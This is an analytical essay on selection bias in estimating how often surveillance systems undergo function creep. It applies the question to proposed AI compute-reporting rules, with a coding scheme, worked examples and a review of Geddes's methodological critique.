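# Selection bias in judging how often surveillance systems expand their purpose

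## The argument from past surveillance to compute reporting

Function creep is the growth of a monitoring system beyond its original purpose. Opponents of new monitoring schemes often cite earlier ones that began with one modest purpose and for which officials kept finding more uses. These cases are real, but they may be a poor guide to how often expansion happens. A system that expands attracts journalists, lawsuits and academic papers, while a register that does the same routine work for forty years attracts almost no attention. This would be selection bias, the error of judging a whole group by members that were noticed for an unrepresentative reason. The question now matters for AI policy because governments have begun to write laws that depend on knowing who is training very large AI models, and some critics expect these laws to grow in the same way.

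The US Social Security number is a standard example of a system whose use expanded beyond its original purpose. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history published by the Social Security Administration, the number was created in 1936 solely to track workers' earnings so that the government could calculate their benefits. A 1943 executive order required federal agencies to use it whenever they set up a new system of permanent account numbers, and the tax authorities adopted it in 1962. Later laws required it from bank customers, student borrowers and the families of children applying for school lunches.

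Scholars dispute the exact definition of function creep, which the next section takes up. The rough one will do for now.

### Base rates and comparison classes

Suppose Maria is about to renovate her kitchen and wonders whether the job will go over budget. Twenty households on her street have done the same, and twelve of them overspent, so the base rate is 60%. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of cases, and a forecaster starts from it before looking at anything particular to Maria. The group is called the comparison class (many writers say "reference class"), and she could choose a different one. Five of the twenty households used the builder she has hired, and only one of those five overspent, which gives 20%. Both figures are valid. The smaller group is more like her own case, but it includes only five households.

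Suppose Maria never counts the kitchens and relies on what she has heard at parties. She has heard nine stories, eight of them about overspending, because people seldom talk about a kitchen that came in on budget. She would put her chances of overspending near 90%. Every story she heard is true, but her estimate is far too high because she never heard about the other eleven kitchens.

### Compute, and what a reporting duty asks

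"Compute" is the AI industry's word for the processing power used to train or run a model. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) use 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. If the threshold were 5 × 10^24 FLOP, this run would exceed it, while a run of the same length on a hundred of these chips would fall well short.

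Regulators like compute as a measure for practical reasons. Lisa Lu's legal analysis *Compute Monitoring* (2025) notes that compute is measurable, that a few firms in the supply chain control most of it, and that large models cannot do without it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as a way to decide which potentially dangerous models face duties such as reporting and evaluation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that thresholds also leave small developers alone, but that nobody has settled which of the many computations in a model's development should count toward the total.

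Compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a government about large training runs, the models they produce or the computing clusters used. In its simplest form, a developer tallies the compute used in a run and notifies an authority if the total crosses a threshold. The duty does not itself prevent anyone from training a model, but it raises the question of how the authority would know whether a developer had reported truthfully, or at all. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre covers these problems separately, with one part on verifying the amounts that developers declare and another on verifying that no training run goes undeclared. Finding undeclared runs requires an authority to look beyond the firms that came forward.

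### The argument and who makes it

In its general form the argument runs like this:

1. Many surveillance systems built for a narrow purpose have expanded.
2. The known cases are a fair sample of all such systems.
3. Compute reporting resembles them.

Therefore compute reporting will probably expand.

The conclusion follows only if the known cases are a fair sample of surveillance systems, though hardly anyone states this claim. Forty known expansions could fairly be called "many" whether they came from fifty systems, a rate of 80%, or from four thousand, a rate of 1%. One case is enough to show that expansion is possible, but showing that it is probable requires the sampling claim.

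In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) uses a version of this argument against AI regulation in general. He was responding to the US Department of War, which declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel cites three laws. The Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting, as he puts it, every phone record in America. The supply chain power came from a 2018 defence bill meant to keep components from the Chinese firm Huawei out of military hardware. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon also threatened to use, was a Korean War law that served to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running. Patel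 asks why, if officials do this with laws unrelated to AI, they should be given an apparatus designed for controlling it.

Of Patel's three examples, only the phone records programme was a monitoring system. The other two are powers to compel or exclude companies, so they are better evidence of how governments treat broad powers than of what happens to registers. Patel also chose all three because they went wrong. His larger worry is that a government can make vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" mean whatever it wants. That worry doesn't depend on any sample of past cases, but it applies less to a rule that requires reporting any run above a set number of FLOP than to the agency he has in mind, which is modelled on nuclear or financial regulators. He grants that some regulation may be inevitable and would prefer bans on specific destructive uses.

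Other critics make arguments specific to compute. A commenter responding to the essay *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* objects that watching data centres works only while training needs data centres. If developers learn to train large models across ordinary internet connections, which researchers are working on, the commenter expects the monitoring proposals "to simply become more invasive". The same commenter doubts that governments would choose a version that protects privacy even if engineers could build one. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a ratchet in which chipmakers design a product that falls just outside the rule, that product becomes the cheapest way to train AI, and officials who don't want to be caught out twice redraw the rule far more widely. Both commenters identify a cause of expansion, so their arguments would keep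 some force even if the historical record turned out to be useless.

Lu takes a position between the camps. She accepts that governments can probably require routine, objective figures such as processing power used or training time. She worries about the next step, in which a government makes cloud companies inspect customers' data to determine whether a large computation is a dangerous model or a harmless one of the same size. She points to a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have made cloud providers report foreign customers' training runs, with names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, when the model had capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The draft did not explain how anyone would determine those capabilities, so a provider trying to comply might have had to examine the model's inputs or training data, which goes well beyond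 measuring usage. But the proposal was broad from its first draft, so it is not evidence that a narrow rule later widened.

Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, goes further than any of them, though he writes about algorithmic systems in general. For example, an employer may use a system that controls workers' access to company grounds to track attendance or check for face masks. Kornweitz thinks such changes should not be treated as exceptions, because people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. If he is right, the base rate of repurposing is close to one, and it hardly matters how cases are sampled. But he reaches this view by analysing what these systems are, supported by a few cases, and he does not count the systems that were never repurposed.

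### How defenders answer

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest reply in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips jointly. The plan includes a form of compute reporting, under which data centres that train AI would post basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, to a public database. It also goes much further. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would be registered and inspected, and software would eventually let either government halt the chips.

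Alexander separates the direct costs of a regulation from the indirect ones, where enforcement justifies a wider growth of government power. He agrees that indirect costs can be large, citing the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. But he argues that chip rules are more like the controls on prescription drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. These controls greatly irritate doctors and patients but have not created a police state. He expects chip factories to be even easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. He says readers' prior should be that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance among US industries to about the 95th, and otherwise have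 little effect on the balance between freedom and oppression.

Alexander's argument relies on a comparison class and has the same weakness as Patel's. He picks prescription controls because they did not expand beyond their original limits, but his essay has just described another branch of drug law that did. Someone who starts from the cocaine ban gets a different prior. His percentiles measure how annoying a rule would be, and he gives no probability that it would expand, which is the quantity in dispute.

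The published record may be missing expansions as well as uneventful systems. He reports that in January 2026 the US government quietly required AI chipmakers to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, along with several other controls, and that he doesn't recall hearing about any of it at the time. If that can happen in such a closely watched industry, an old register could take on new duties without anyone writing about it.

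The people who proposed compute governance concede part of the critics' case. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists threats to privacy, leaks of sensitive information and concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and proposes safeguards against them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using the threshold as a first filter to identify models for notification, which can be followed by closer scrutiny such as model evaluations. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds over time and add other measures. The people designing these systems therefore already plan for them to change, and any count of purpose creep will depend on whether it includes planned changes.

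### What each premise needs

Whether many systems have expanded depends on what one counts, as the section on definitions explains, though this claim sounds like the safest of the three. Even the Social Security number's expansion was partly reversed. In 1999 Congress repealed a requirement to show the number on driver's licences, and a 2008 executive order made its use in new federal record systems optional.

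The argument depends most on the fair-sample claim. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021), the first paper to analyse the term at length, begins by calling function creep a well-known phenomenon, then corrects this to "a well-referenced phenomenon". Hundreds of publications use the term every year, but that number measures how often people write about function creep, and a single notorious database can account for a good share of the references. Four sections address this claim, covering how documentation distorts the record, the parallel problem in research on whether government agencies ever cease to exist, the lists of surveillance systems that are complete enough to count, and the steps from a count to a rate.

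It is unclear how closely compute reporting resembles past surveillance systems, a question discussed in the sections on what has happened to compute reporting so far and on the choice of comparison cases. The Social Security number spread because nearly everyone already had one, which made it convenient for each new agency to use. A list of a few dozen training runs would not be convenient for other agencies in that way. But the cloud companies that might have to supply the list hold enormous quantities of other people's data, and Lu worries about that part of the system.

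### Why the size of the rate matters

One of Alexander's readers, replying to another commenter, suggested that chip rules might lead to many further regulations and added: "I do not know how to predict the likelihood that it would. Do you?" A legislator needs an estimate of that likelihood. Let *b* be the value of a reporting law after paperwork and other direct costs, *h* the harm if it expands in a damaging way, and *p* the probability that it does. The law is worth passing when *b* is greater than *p* × *h*, so the break-even probability is *b*/*h*. If a damaging expansion would be four times as bad as the law is good, the break-even probability is 25%, and the decision depends on whether the record supports 10% or 60%.

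With other values of *h* and *b*, the rate matters less. Patel expects AI to run most of the economy and the state, and thinks government control over it would be far worse than mass surveillance. If that makes *h* a hundred times *b*, the break-even rate falls to 1%, and a history in which 95% of registers stayed narrow would still count against the law. Alexander sees the law as paperwork for a few very large companies, so he might tolerate even a high rate of expansion. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how much is at stake, which counting past systems can't settle.

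The probability *p* in this calculation also refers only to damaging expansions. One expansion of the Social Security number's use was for Medicare enrolment in 1965, which few people would class with a secret programme to collect phone records. A count that includes both kinds of expansion will overstate *p*, even if its list of systems is complete.

The rate also affects how much a legislator should give up for safeguards. If an expiry date or an outside auditor would cut the chance of damaging expansion from 30% to 10%, it is worth up to a fifth of *h*. If the chance was only 2% to begin with, the same safeguard can be worth at most a fiftieth of *h*, and its drawbacks may outweigh that.

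## What counts as function creep

Estimating what share of monitoring systems expand requires a rule for deciding whether a given system has expanded, and people who write about function creep do not share one. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, gives the most common definition as the gradual widening of a technology's use beyond its original purpose. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, a study of police DNA databases, include any change in how people use a technology, especially an addition, whether or not it is gradual. Prins, de Vries and colleagues (2011), in *Function creep en privacy*, also include linking two systems that have different functions.

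Legal definitions of function creep can be much narrower. *Privacy by Design* (2015), a chapter on automated border control, equates it with a breach of the purpose specification principle, the data protection rule that anyone who collects personal data must say what it is for. Suppose a parliament votes, after a public debate, to let the tax office search a register of car owners. Dahl and Sætnan would call that function creep, but it probably doesn't meet the legal definition, because the new law openly specifies the new purpose.

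### Koops's definition, term by term

Koops noticed that authors rarely explain why they say "function creep" when they could have said "innovation". The word "creep" can suggest slowness, invisibility, stealth or uncanniness, and Koops found the literature unclear about which of these is the problem. He defines function creep more narrowly, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

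A *data-processing system* could be a DNA register or a list of large training runs. Patel's two examples of powers over companies are not data-processing systems.

The system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. The definition does not specify who decides what is proper.

*Transformative* means that the change is in kind. A database of murder suspects that grows from 400 people to 4,000 is still the same sort of database, but it arguably becomes a different sort if the police start adding burglars. Koops says that function creep looks like linear change but isn't.

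*Imperceptibly* modifies "transformative", so people may see every step and still miss that the steps add up to something new. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) traces an example in Swedish law on preventive surveillance, which targets people before the police suspect them of a particular crime. A 1973 law let the police tap the phones of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as terrorists but could not safely send home. It usually covered between zero and three people a year, and in the late 1980s two official inquiries refused to extend such powers more widely. In 2007 the government did extend them, in a public bill that it presented as a small step, citing the 1973 law as proof that the new measures were not unprecedented.

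*Therewith contestable* means that people can object to the change because they did not notice at the time that it was transformative. A change can be contestable even if nobody has objected to it. Koops thinks that calling something function creep is useful in an argument because the speaker points out a qualitative change and demands the debate that never took place.

### Why the definition resists counting

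Counting cases requires coders, who read each system's history and assign it to categories. They would have three problems applying Koops's definition.

A coder first has to decide who failed to perceive the change, and when. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, describe how the Danish police DNA database was set up in 2000 for crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, and then used against burglars. Nobody had mentioned burglary in six years of political debate about the database. But when the police on the island of Bornholm caught a burglar with it in early 2001, the case became public almost at once. The documents may not show whether the members of parliament who set up the database noticed that its purpose had shifted.

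Whether a new use is contestable depends on the coder's own views. A coder who trusts the police may see nothing to contest in using a surveillance system to catch burglars, while one who doesn't may find every new use contestable.

The third problem is the worst for estimating a rate. If nobody has reported function creep in a system, either the system has stayed narrow or it has changed in a way that nobody has perceived yet. A coder can't tell which, and so can't reliably fill in the "no" column. The "yes" column can include only changes that somebody eventually perceived. None of this counts against Koops's definition for its intended purpose, which is to structure debates about particular systems.

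### Kornweitz's objection

Kornweitz, who regards repurposing as normal for algorithmic systems, objects that Koops and like-minded writers assume a system has a clearly bounded set of functions and that its designers can control what people do with it. He adds that whoever holds power over the people in a system usually decides its purpose.

One of his cases is the World Food Programme, a United Nations agency that stores biometric data on aid recipients in its SCOPE database. When the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data company with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might think they were supplying data to the Americans and retaliate against them. The agency said that Palantir had no access to SCOPE data. If so, the database's use had not changed, but a hypothetical use had still put people in danger.

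This is a gap in Koops's definition, and a codebook based on written records would share it. But widening the definition to cover feared uses would be a mistake, because any system would then count if its observers were suspicious enough, and the rate would mostly measure distrust of governments. It seems better to record such harms separately.

Kornweitz also gives an example of creep he approves of. Researchers reused the output of a health risk algorithm to check it for racial bias. They found that the algorithm used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for need. Since hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients, it rated them healthier than white patients who were equally sick. A system's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to which uses are good, but a coder can still use it as a fixed baseline for measuring change.

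Others had already made similar arguments about policy and technology in general. De Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* (Dutch for "How likely is function creep?"), argues that function creep is inherent in policy development because policymakers always want new instruments, and that it is almost impossible to prevent. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, calls it an inherent feature of innovation and warns about the privacy risks. But de Vries answers the question in his title with theories of policymaking and, like Kornweitz, offers no count. These arguments concern how easily people can repurpose a system. Only a count of what actually happened to systems would show how often people do so.

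### Naarttijärvi's three kinds of change

From the Swedish record Naarttijärvi separates function creep from two other developments that critics often put under the same name.

In the strict sense, function creep means that lawmakers widen the range of people or matters under surveillance step by step, as with the 2007 extension of preventive surveillance.

Altered affordances are changes in what officials can do under the same legal power as technology changes. In the 1960s the Swedish police could register the numbers that someone called from a landline. Today the same kind of data, known as metadata, can show where a person's phone is from minute to minute. Naarttijärvi found that lawmakers kept reusing the old assessment of the intrusion on privacy, almost word for word.

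In a safeguard rollback, the purpose stays much the same but the protections get weaker. The 2007 law required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation later found this standard hard to satisfy, and since 2015 a "significant risk" has been enough. The requirement is lower still for members of an organisation that poses such a risk.

All three can harm the people under surveillance, but they are better counted separately. If altered affordances count as expansion, nearly every system that handled data between 1990 and today has expanded, because computers got faster. The rate would then be close to 100% and would be of little use for judging how governments behave. Rollbacks do reflect decisions, and a critic could fairly want them counted. But they call for a different remedy, such as a law that makes safeguards hard to amend,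 so a legislator would want to know their frequency separately.

### A codebook

The unit to count is an *expansion*, a neutral term for a recorded change that adds a purpose, a user (an organisation with access), a group of people covered or a kind of data. A coder can look for each of these in documents without deciding whether anybody noticed or objected. The table sets out one possible codebook.

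| Field | What the coder records | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The purpose in the law or notice that set up the system, copied word for word, with its date | Ignore speeches and later summaries. If the text allows any lawful use, write "open-ended" |
| What changed | Any added purpose, user, group of people or kind of data; separately, any longer retention of data or weaker safeguard | Only the first four make an expansion |
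| Authority | New law, reinterpretation of an existing law, or no authority | If no document settles it, write "unknown" |
| Size | Major or minor, with the numbers behind the choice | Major if the change at least doubles the people covered, or lets officials act against someone on a ground outside the stated purpose |
| Reversal | The date and extent of any repeal, withdrawal or court ruling | A reversed expansion still counts, with its end date |

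The coder also needs to know what counts as one system. The Swedish law of 2007 was a new statute, so someone who counts statutes would find two systems, neither of which expanded. Defining a system by its organisation and method seems more sensible. The Swedish Security Service was intercepting communications as a preventive measure before 2007 and could do so to more people afterwards, so by this definition there is one system with one expansion.

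The size rule is the most arbitrary. A different writer might draw the line at a 50% increase, so the coder records the numbers to let others redraw it. A finer scale is possible. Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling, in Straub's collection, describe a project at a Max Planck institute in Freiburg that scores German surveillance powers on a provisional ten-step scale of intrusiveness. The score depends on factors such as how long a measure lasts, how many people it affects and what officials may do with the data. Nearly every German state gets a different score for police requests for telephone traffic data to prevent crime, and the scores differ by up to a full point. Such a scale would capture small changes that "major or minor" misses, but it would require many more judgements per system.

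The Danish DNA database is a good test case. Its stated purpose covers a short list of serious crimes, but in the autumn of 2000 the Bornholm police began using it for burglary too. They were not allowed to register known burglars, but Bøge and Lauritsen explain that a loophole let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, including saliva on cigarette butts and drink bottles. The authority for the change is therefore classed as "reinterpretation". The change counts as major because it led to the arrest of a man whom prosecutors eventually charged with 44 counts of burglary and theft. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined.

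A second expansion followed in 2005, when a new law added a group of people by allowing the police to register burglars, drug dealers and most others charged with imprisonable offences. A third expansion is harder to code. By 2004 the Danish police were routinely exchanging profiles with other European forces, which added users, and a 2005 treaty provided for an automatic network among national databases. The network was due in 2011, but the Danish database was still not fully connected to it in 2017. A sensible rule is to date an expansion from its first use and also record the date of authorisation. The informal exchanges then count as an expansion from 2004 at the latest, with the authority coded as "unknown" unless a document turns up.

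Better laboratory technique also contributed. The old method of analysis needed visible blood or semen, which burglars seldom leave behind, while the new one worked on tiny traces. Under Naarttijärvi's scheme, this is an altered affordance. It made the new purpose possible, but the police still had to choose it, and the coder dates the expansion from that choice.

### Hard cases

The most common difficulty is how to classify an expansion that a legislature debates and passes openly. In Canada, Cape Breton Spectator's *Back to the DNA Bank* (2023) reports that changes to the law in 2008 raised the number of offences that can put someone in the national DNA database to more than 350. The newspaper calls this mission creep, and the federal privacy commissioner's office was raising concerns by 2009. Others would say that a parliament changing its own law in public is ordinary government. The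 codebook counts it as an expansion and records "new law", so that readers can decide whether it is function creep. Forecasts should include such cases, because a critic of compute reporting may worry that a first law makes a second easier to pass, even if no one acts by stealth. The Swedish government's use of its 1973 law as a precedent is some evidence for this.

If a surveillance system's founding law allows "any public purpose", no later use can go beyond it. Counting the system as narrow would make vague drafting look like restraint, but counting it as expanded would be false because nothing was added. The coder marks it "open-ended", and the analyst leaves such systems out of the rate and reports how many there were.

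Some systems come to cover more people even though nobody changes the rule. Suppose a law covers every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and the cost of computation halves every two years. A run at the threshold that costs $40 million in the first year costs $10 million four years later. Smaller firms now have to report, although nobody had them in mind. This is not an expansion, because the text is the same, but the coder should record how many developers the rule covered each year, since a critic will reasonably care about that number. If the regulator then lowers the threshold, that is an expansion and goes in the table. Raising it to keep small firms out narrows the system.

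Some expansions are welcome to almost everyone. The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and since the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 it has also supplied data to tsunami warning centres. This adds a purpose and new users, but few people would call it creepy, so a coder working from Koops's definition would probably leave it out. Here it counts as a minor expansion because the new use doesn't expose anyone to official action. The research that checked the health algorithm for bias would also count as minor, if the researchers were new users at all, which is doubtful for a single study.

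A police officer who looks up a former partner's address breaks the rules without changing them, so the coder records misuse rather than expansion. If the organisation adopts the practice, for instance by training staff in it or knowingly letting it continue, the coder records an expansion with "no authority". The Danish burglary work counts as an expansion even though it began with one small police force, because it was the force's policy, and most other districts soon copied it.

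Merged databases are hard to count because one decision can expand several systems. If a law lets the staff of register A search register B, register B has a new user and register A has a new kind of data, so both have expanded. If one law links six registers, treating the six expansions as independent events would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because they all stem from a single vote. Each linked system therefore gets its own row, and the rows share an event number. Coders should record who can see what after the link, however officials describe it. Pika Šarf, another contributor to Straub's collection, notes that EU documents call the linking of the Union's border and asylum databases a technical concept, "rather than legal or political".

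### Ten invented systems

The same histories can give very different rates of function creep, depending on the definition. The ten systems below are invented, and each has at most one later development. Under the strict definition, a system counts only if it had a major expansion without a new law. Under the middle definition, any major expansion counts, whatever its legal authority. Under the loose definition, any recorded use outside the stated purpose, longer retention or wider reach is enough.

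| System and stated purpose | Later change | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle register, to prove ownership | New law gives the tax office access | no | yes | yes |
| Toll cameras, to bill drivers | Police read the toll law as allowing searches for suspects | yes | yes | yes |
| School meals register, to pay caterers | None | no | no | no |
| Seabed sensors, to detect nuclear tests | States agree to share data for tsunami warnings | no | no | yes |
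| Pesticide sales register, to trace poisonings | Retention rises from five years to ten | no | no | yes |
| Reports of cash deals above a fixed sum, to detect money laundering | Inflation brings in more customers | no | no | yes |
| City cameras, for "any public purpose" | Several new uses | no | no | no |
| Prescription database, to stop double prescribing | One clerk looks up a neighbour | no | no | yes |
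| Housing benefit records, to pay rent | New law links them to tax records for fraud checks | no | yes | yes |
| Livestock register, to trace disease | New law adds all pet owners; a later government repeals it | no | yes | yes |
| **Rate** | | **10%** | **40%** | **80%** |

The rate ranges from 10% to 80% depending on the definition, even though nobody has hidden or invented a case. The break-even probability in the earlier example was 25%, so these ten systems would count in favour of the reporting law on the strict definition and against it on the other two.

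Smaller choices also change the middle rate. Leaving out the open-ended city cameras raises it from 40% to 44%. Counting only expansions still in force lowers it to 30%, because that excludes the one involving pet owners.

The most likely error is to count with one definition and interpret the result with another. Someone who reads that 80% of systems "expanded" may think of police searching toll records, without realising that the figure includes a tsunami warning and a clerk's snooping. Conversely, a defender of a new register could cite the 10% and forget the three systems whose expansion parliament approved. For a legislator deciding on a new reporting law, the middle definition is probably the most useful, since a major expansion burdens people whether or not a later parliament votes for it. It is still only a proxy for damage, because some expansions, such as the fraud checks in the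 ninth row, might be worth having.

The strict and middle rates use the same five fields, so the coders only have to code them once. Anyone who prefers another definition can recompute the rate from those codes.

### Agreement between coders

A codebook is only useful if two people who apply it get roughly the same answers. The usual test is to have them code the same systems independently and then compare their results.

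Suppose they code 50 systems for major expansion. Both say yes to 15 and no to 25. For eight systems the first coder says yes and the second no, and for two it is the other way round. They agree on 40 out of 50, or 80%. But two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers correct for chance. The first coder said yes to 46% of systems and the second to 34%. If they had given those answers independently, they would both say yes to 0.46 × 0.34 = 16% of the systems and both say no to 0.54 × 0.66 = 36%, which makes 51% before rounding. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

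κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles more than two coders, missing data and ordered categories. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. The coders' kappa here falls short of that standard, and their disagreement changes the result: one coder's judgments give a rate of 46% and the other's give 34%.

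Raw percentage agreement is particularly misleading for rare outcomes. Suppose the same two people apply the strict definition to 50 systems. Both say no to 46 and yes to one, and they split on three, two of which only the first coder flagged. They agree on 94% of the systems, but kappa is about 0.37. Reporting only the 94% would hide the fact that they agreed on just one of the four systems that either coder flagged as strict function creep.

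Coders should measure their agreement separately for each field, since it will probably be high for reversals, which have dates, and lower for authority. The Swedish record includes a case on which careful coders would differ. In 2008 the country's signals intelligence agency gained the power to collect communications from fibre-optic cables. The police and the Security Service could receive its reports but could not tell it what to collect until 2013. One coder might say that these two bodies were users all along, and another that they became users in 2013. The coders should discuss the case, write down a rule (for example, that a body becomes a user when it can first order a search), and test the rule on systems that neither has seen, because agreement on the old ones could simply reflect their discussion.

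Coders can agree and still be wrong. Two coders who both read the same campaign group's report will agree with each other and share its omissions, and perhaps its politics. A stronger test would be to have an opponent and a supporter of compute reporting code the same systems. If they found similar rates of function creep, neither side could easily blame the codebook for a result it disliked.

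## How documentation distorts the record

Coders can only assess systems they have heard of, and people write far more about systems that expanded than about systems that didn't. A researcher who studies only known cases of function creep is choosing cases because they show the result under study. Political scientists call this "selecting on the dependent variable" and have argued for decades about how much harm it does.

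### Three arguments that Geddes re-tested

Suppose a researcher wants to know why countries A and B grew faster than countries C to G. She studies A and B closely and finds that both had strict governments. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), explains that the researcher also needs to look at C to G, because they may have had strict governments too. Geddes re-tested three well-known arguments that rested on cases chosen for their outcome, using a wider set of cases for each.

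Scholars had argued that governments speed up growth by controlling workers, based on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and had weak or government-controlled unions. Geddes scored each developing country from 1, where unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or fully controlled unions or workers faced severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, the more repressive ones grew faster, and repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for only 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

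Specialists on East Asia had chosen a region that happened to be growing fast. Average growth there was 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so by choosing the region they had in effect selected for high growth. A study of function creep that looks only at police databases could make the same mistake if police databases expand more often than other registers.

Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In her account, foreign military pressure pushes officials into reforms, powerful landowners resist, and the split gives peasants a chance to rebel. Geddes tested the link between foreign pressure and revolution on Latin American countries whose landowners and villages, in her judgement, fitted Skocpol's description. She looked for countries that had lost a war and had either lost territory or been invaded,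 and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution, and two revolutions happened without a defeat beforehand. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the argument.

The year in which a history ends can distort its conclusions. Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile ended in 1961. He suggested that inflation lets rival groups fight over the national income without violence, and that prices come under control when the groups eventually see that the fight is futile. Chilean prices had risen by 33% in 1959 but rose by only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that those two years were exceptions, which she attributed to a conservative president's stabilisation policy. Similarly, a history of a surveillance system written in the year of a scandal may describe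 a steady expansion of purpose leading up to it, and will miss a court ruling that reverses the expansion two years later.

Geddes was asking about causes, but selecting on the outcome is even worse when the question is how often something happens. In a collection of systems chosen because they expanded, the expansion rate is 100% whether the true rate is 2% or 90%.

### Collier and Mahoney's reply

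Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree that selecting on the outcome can mislead, but they doubt that Geddes's re-tests demonstrate it.

Collier and Mahoney's most technical objection is about the direction of the error. They imagine a study of regional governments in which civic engagement improves performance. If the researcher keeps only the high performers, the measured effect of civic engagement falls from 0.77 to 0.18, because regions with little civic engagement get into that group only if something else raised their performance, which hides much of the effect. Selection on the outcome should therefore weaken a correlation, but Geddes found a stronger one among the fast-growing East Asian countries than elsewhere. Collier and Mahoney suspect that her choice and coding of countries produced part of the contrast. For instance, her comparison of the more advanced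 developing countries appears to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, which were in her East Asian group.

This objection works against the East Asian comparison but less well against the one with five fast growers. Geddes found no correlation there. She faulted scholars for noticing that all five repressed labour and assuming, without checking, that slow-growing countries did not.

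Collier and Mahoney reply that Skocpol limited her theory of revolutions to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies. She explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia, so a test on Latin America couldn't refute her. They also note that Geddes's quotation from Hirschman on Chile leaves out a sentence in which he allows for the opposite reading. They add that stopping a time series at an odd moment causes error, but the error can go either way, so it isn't a bias.

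A critic of surveillance could borrow the defence of Skocpol. If a study found that only 1% of 4,000 government registers had ever expanded, the critic could reply that most of them held records of things like boats and cattle, which nobody was tempted to repurpose, and that the warning was about data the police would want. This reply is fair if the critic decided which registers count before seeing the results, because a critic who decides afterwards can exclude whichever ones never expanded.

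### What studies of expansion are good for

Some methodologists have told researchers to avoid designs in which every case has the same outcome. Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far. When little is known about an outcome, close study of one or two instances may reveal more than a broad comparison by someone who never learns enough about the subject to define it well. Geddes also thinks such studies are ideal for finding out how things come about.

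Studies of expanded surveillance systems show that expansion happens and how it happens. The Danish police went from using DNA in murder investigations to using it in burglary investigations through a loophole for unidentified DNA and a better laboratory technique, and a table of rates would show neither. One case can also refute a general claim. The Danish police made this change without a new law, so expansion doesn't require one, and a safeguard that only controls new laws will miss some cases.

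Researchers can also legitimately compare expansions with each other. Alexander George and Richard Smoke wrote a large study of American attempts at deterrence, nearly all of which failed. When other scholars accused them of biased selection, they answered that they wanted to explain why failures took different forms. A researcher studying function creep could likewise ask why some systems expand by statute and others by reinterpretation, without needing to include systems that stayed narrow.

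But these studies can't show how often systems expand, or which features make expansion more likely. Suppose someone reads the histories of 20 expanded systems and finds that 18 of the founding laws allowed "other lawful purposes". If 72 of 80 systems that stayed narrow had the same clause, it was present in 90% of both groups and doesn't help predict expansion.

*Thinking Clearly with Data* (Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler, 2021) gives a real example of this mistake. In 2009 the terrorism researcher Robert Pape told a committee of the US Congress that foreign occupation motivates suicide attacks, drawing on his study of every suicide campaign since 1980. Even if nearly all the campaigns had targeted occupiers, most occupations might still produce no suicide attacks. A later study compared occupied countries with the rest, and their likelihood of suicide attacks differed by less than one percentage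 point.

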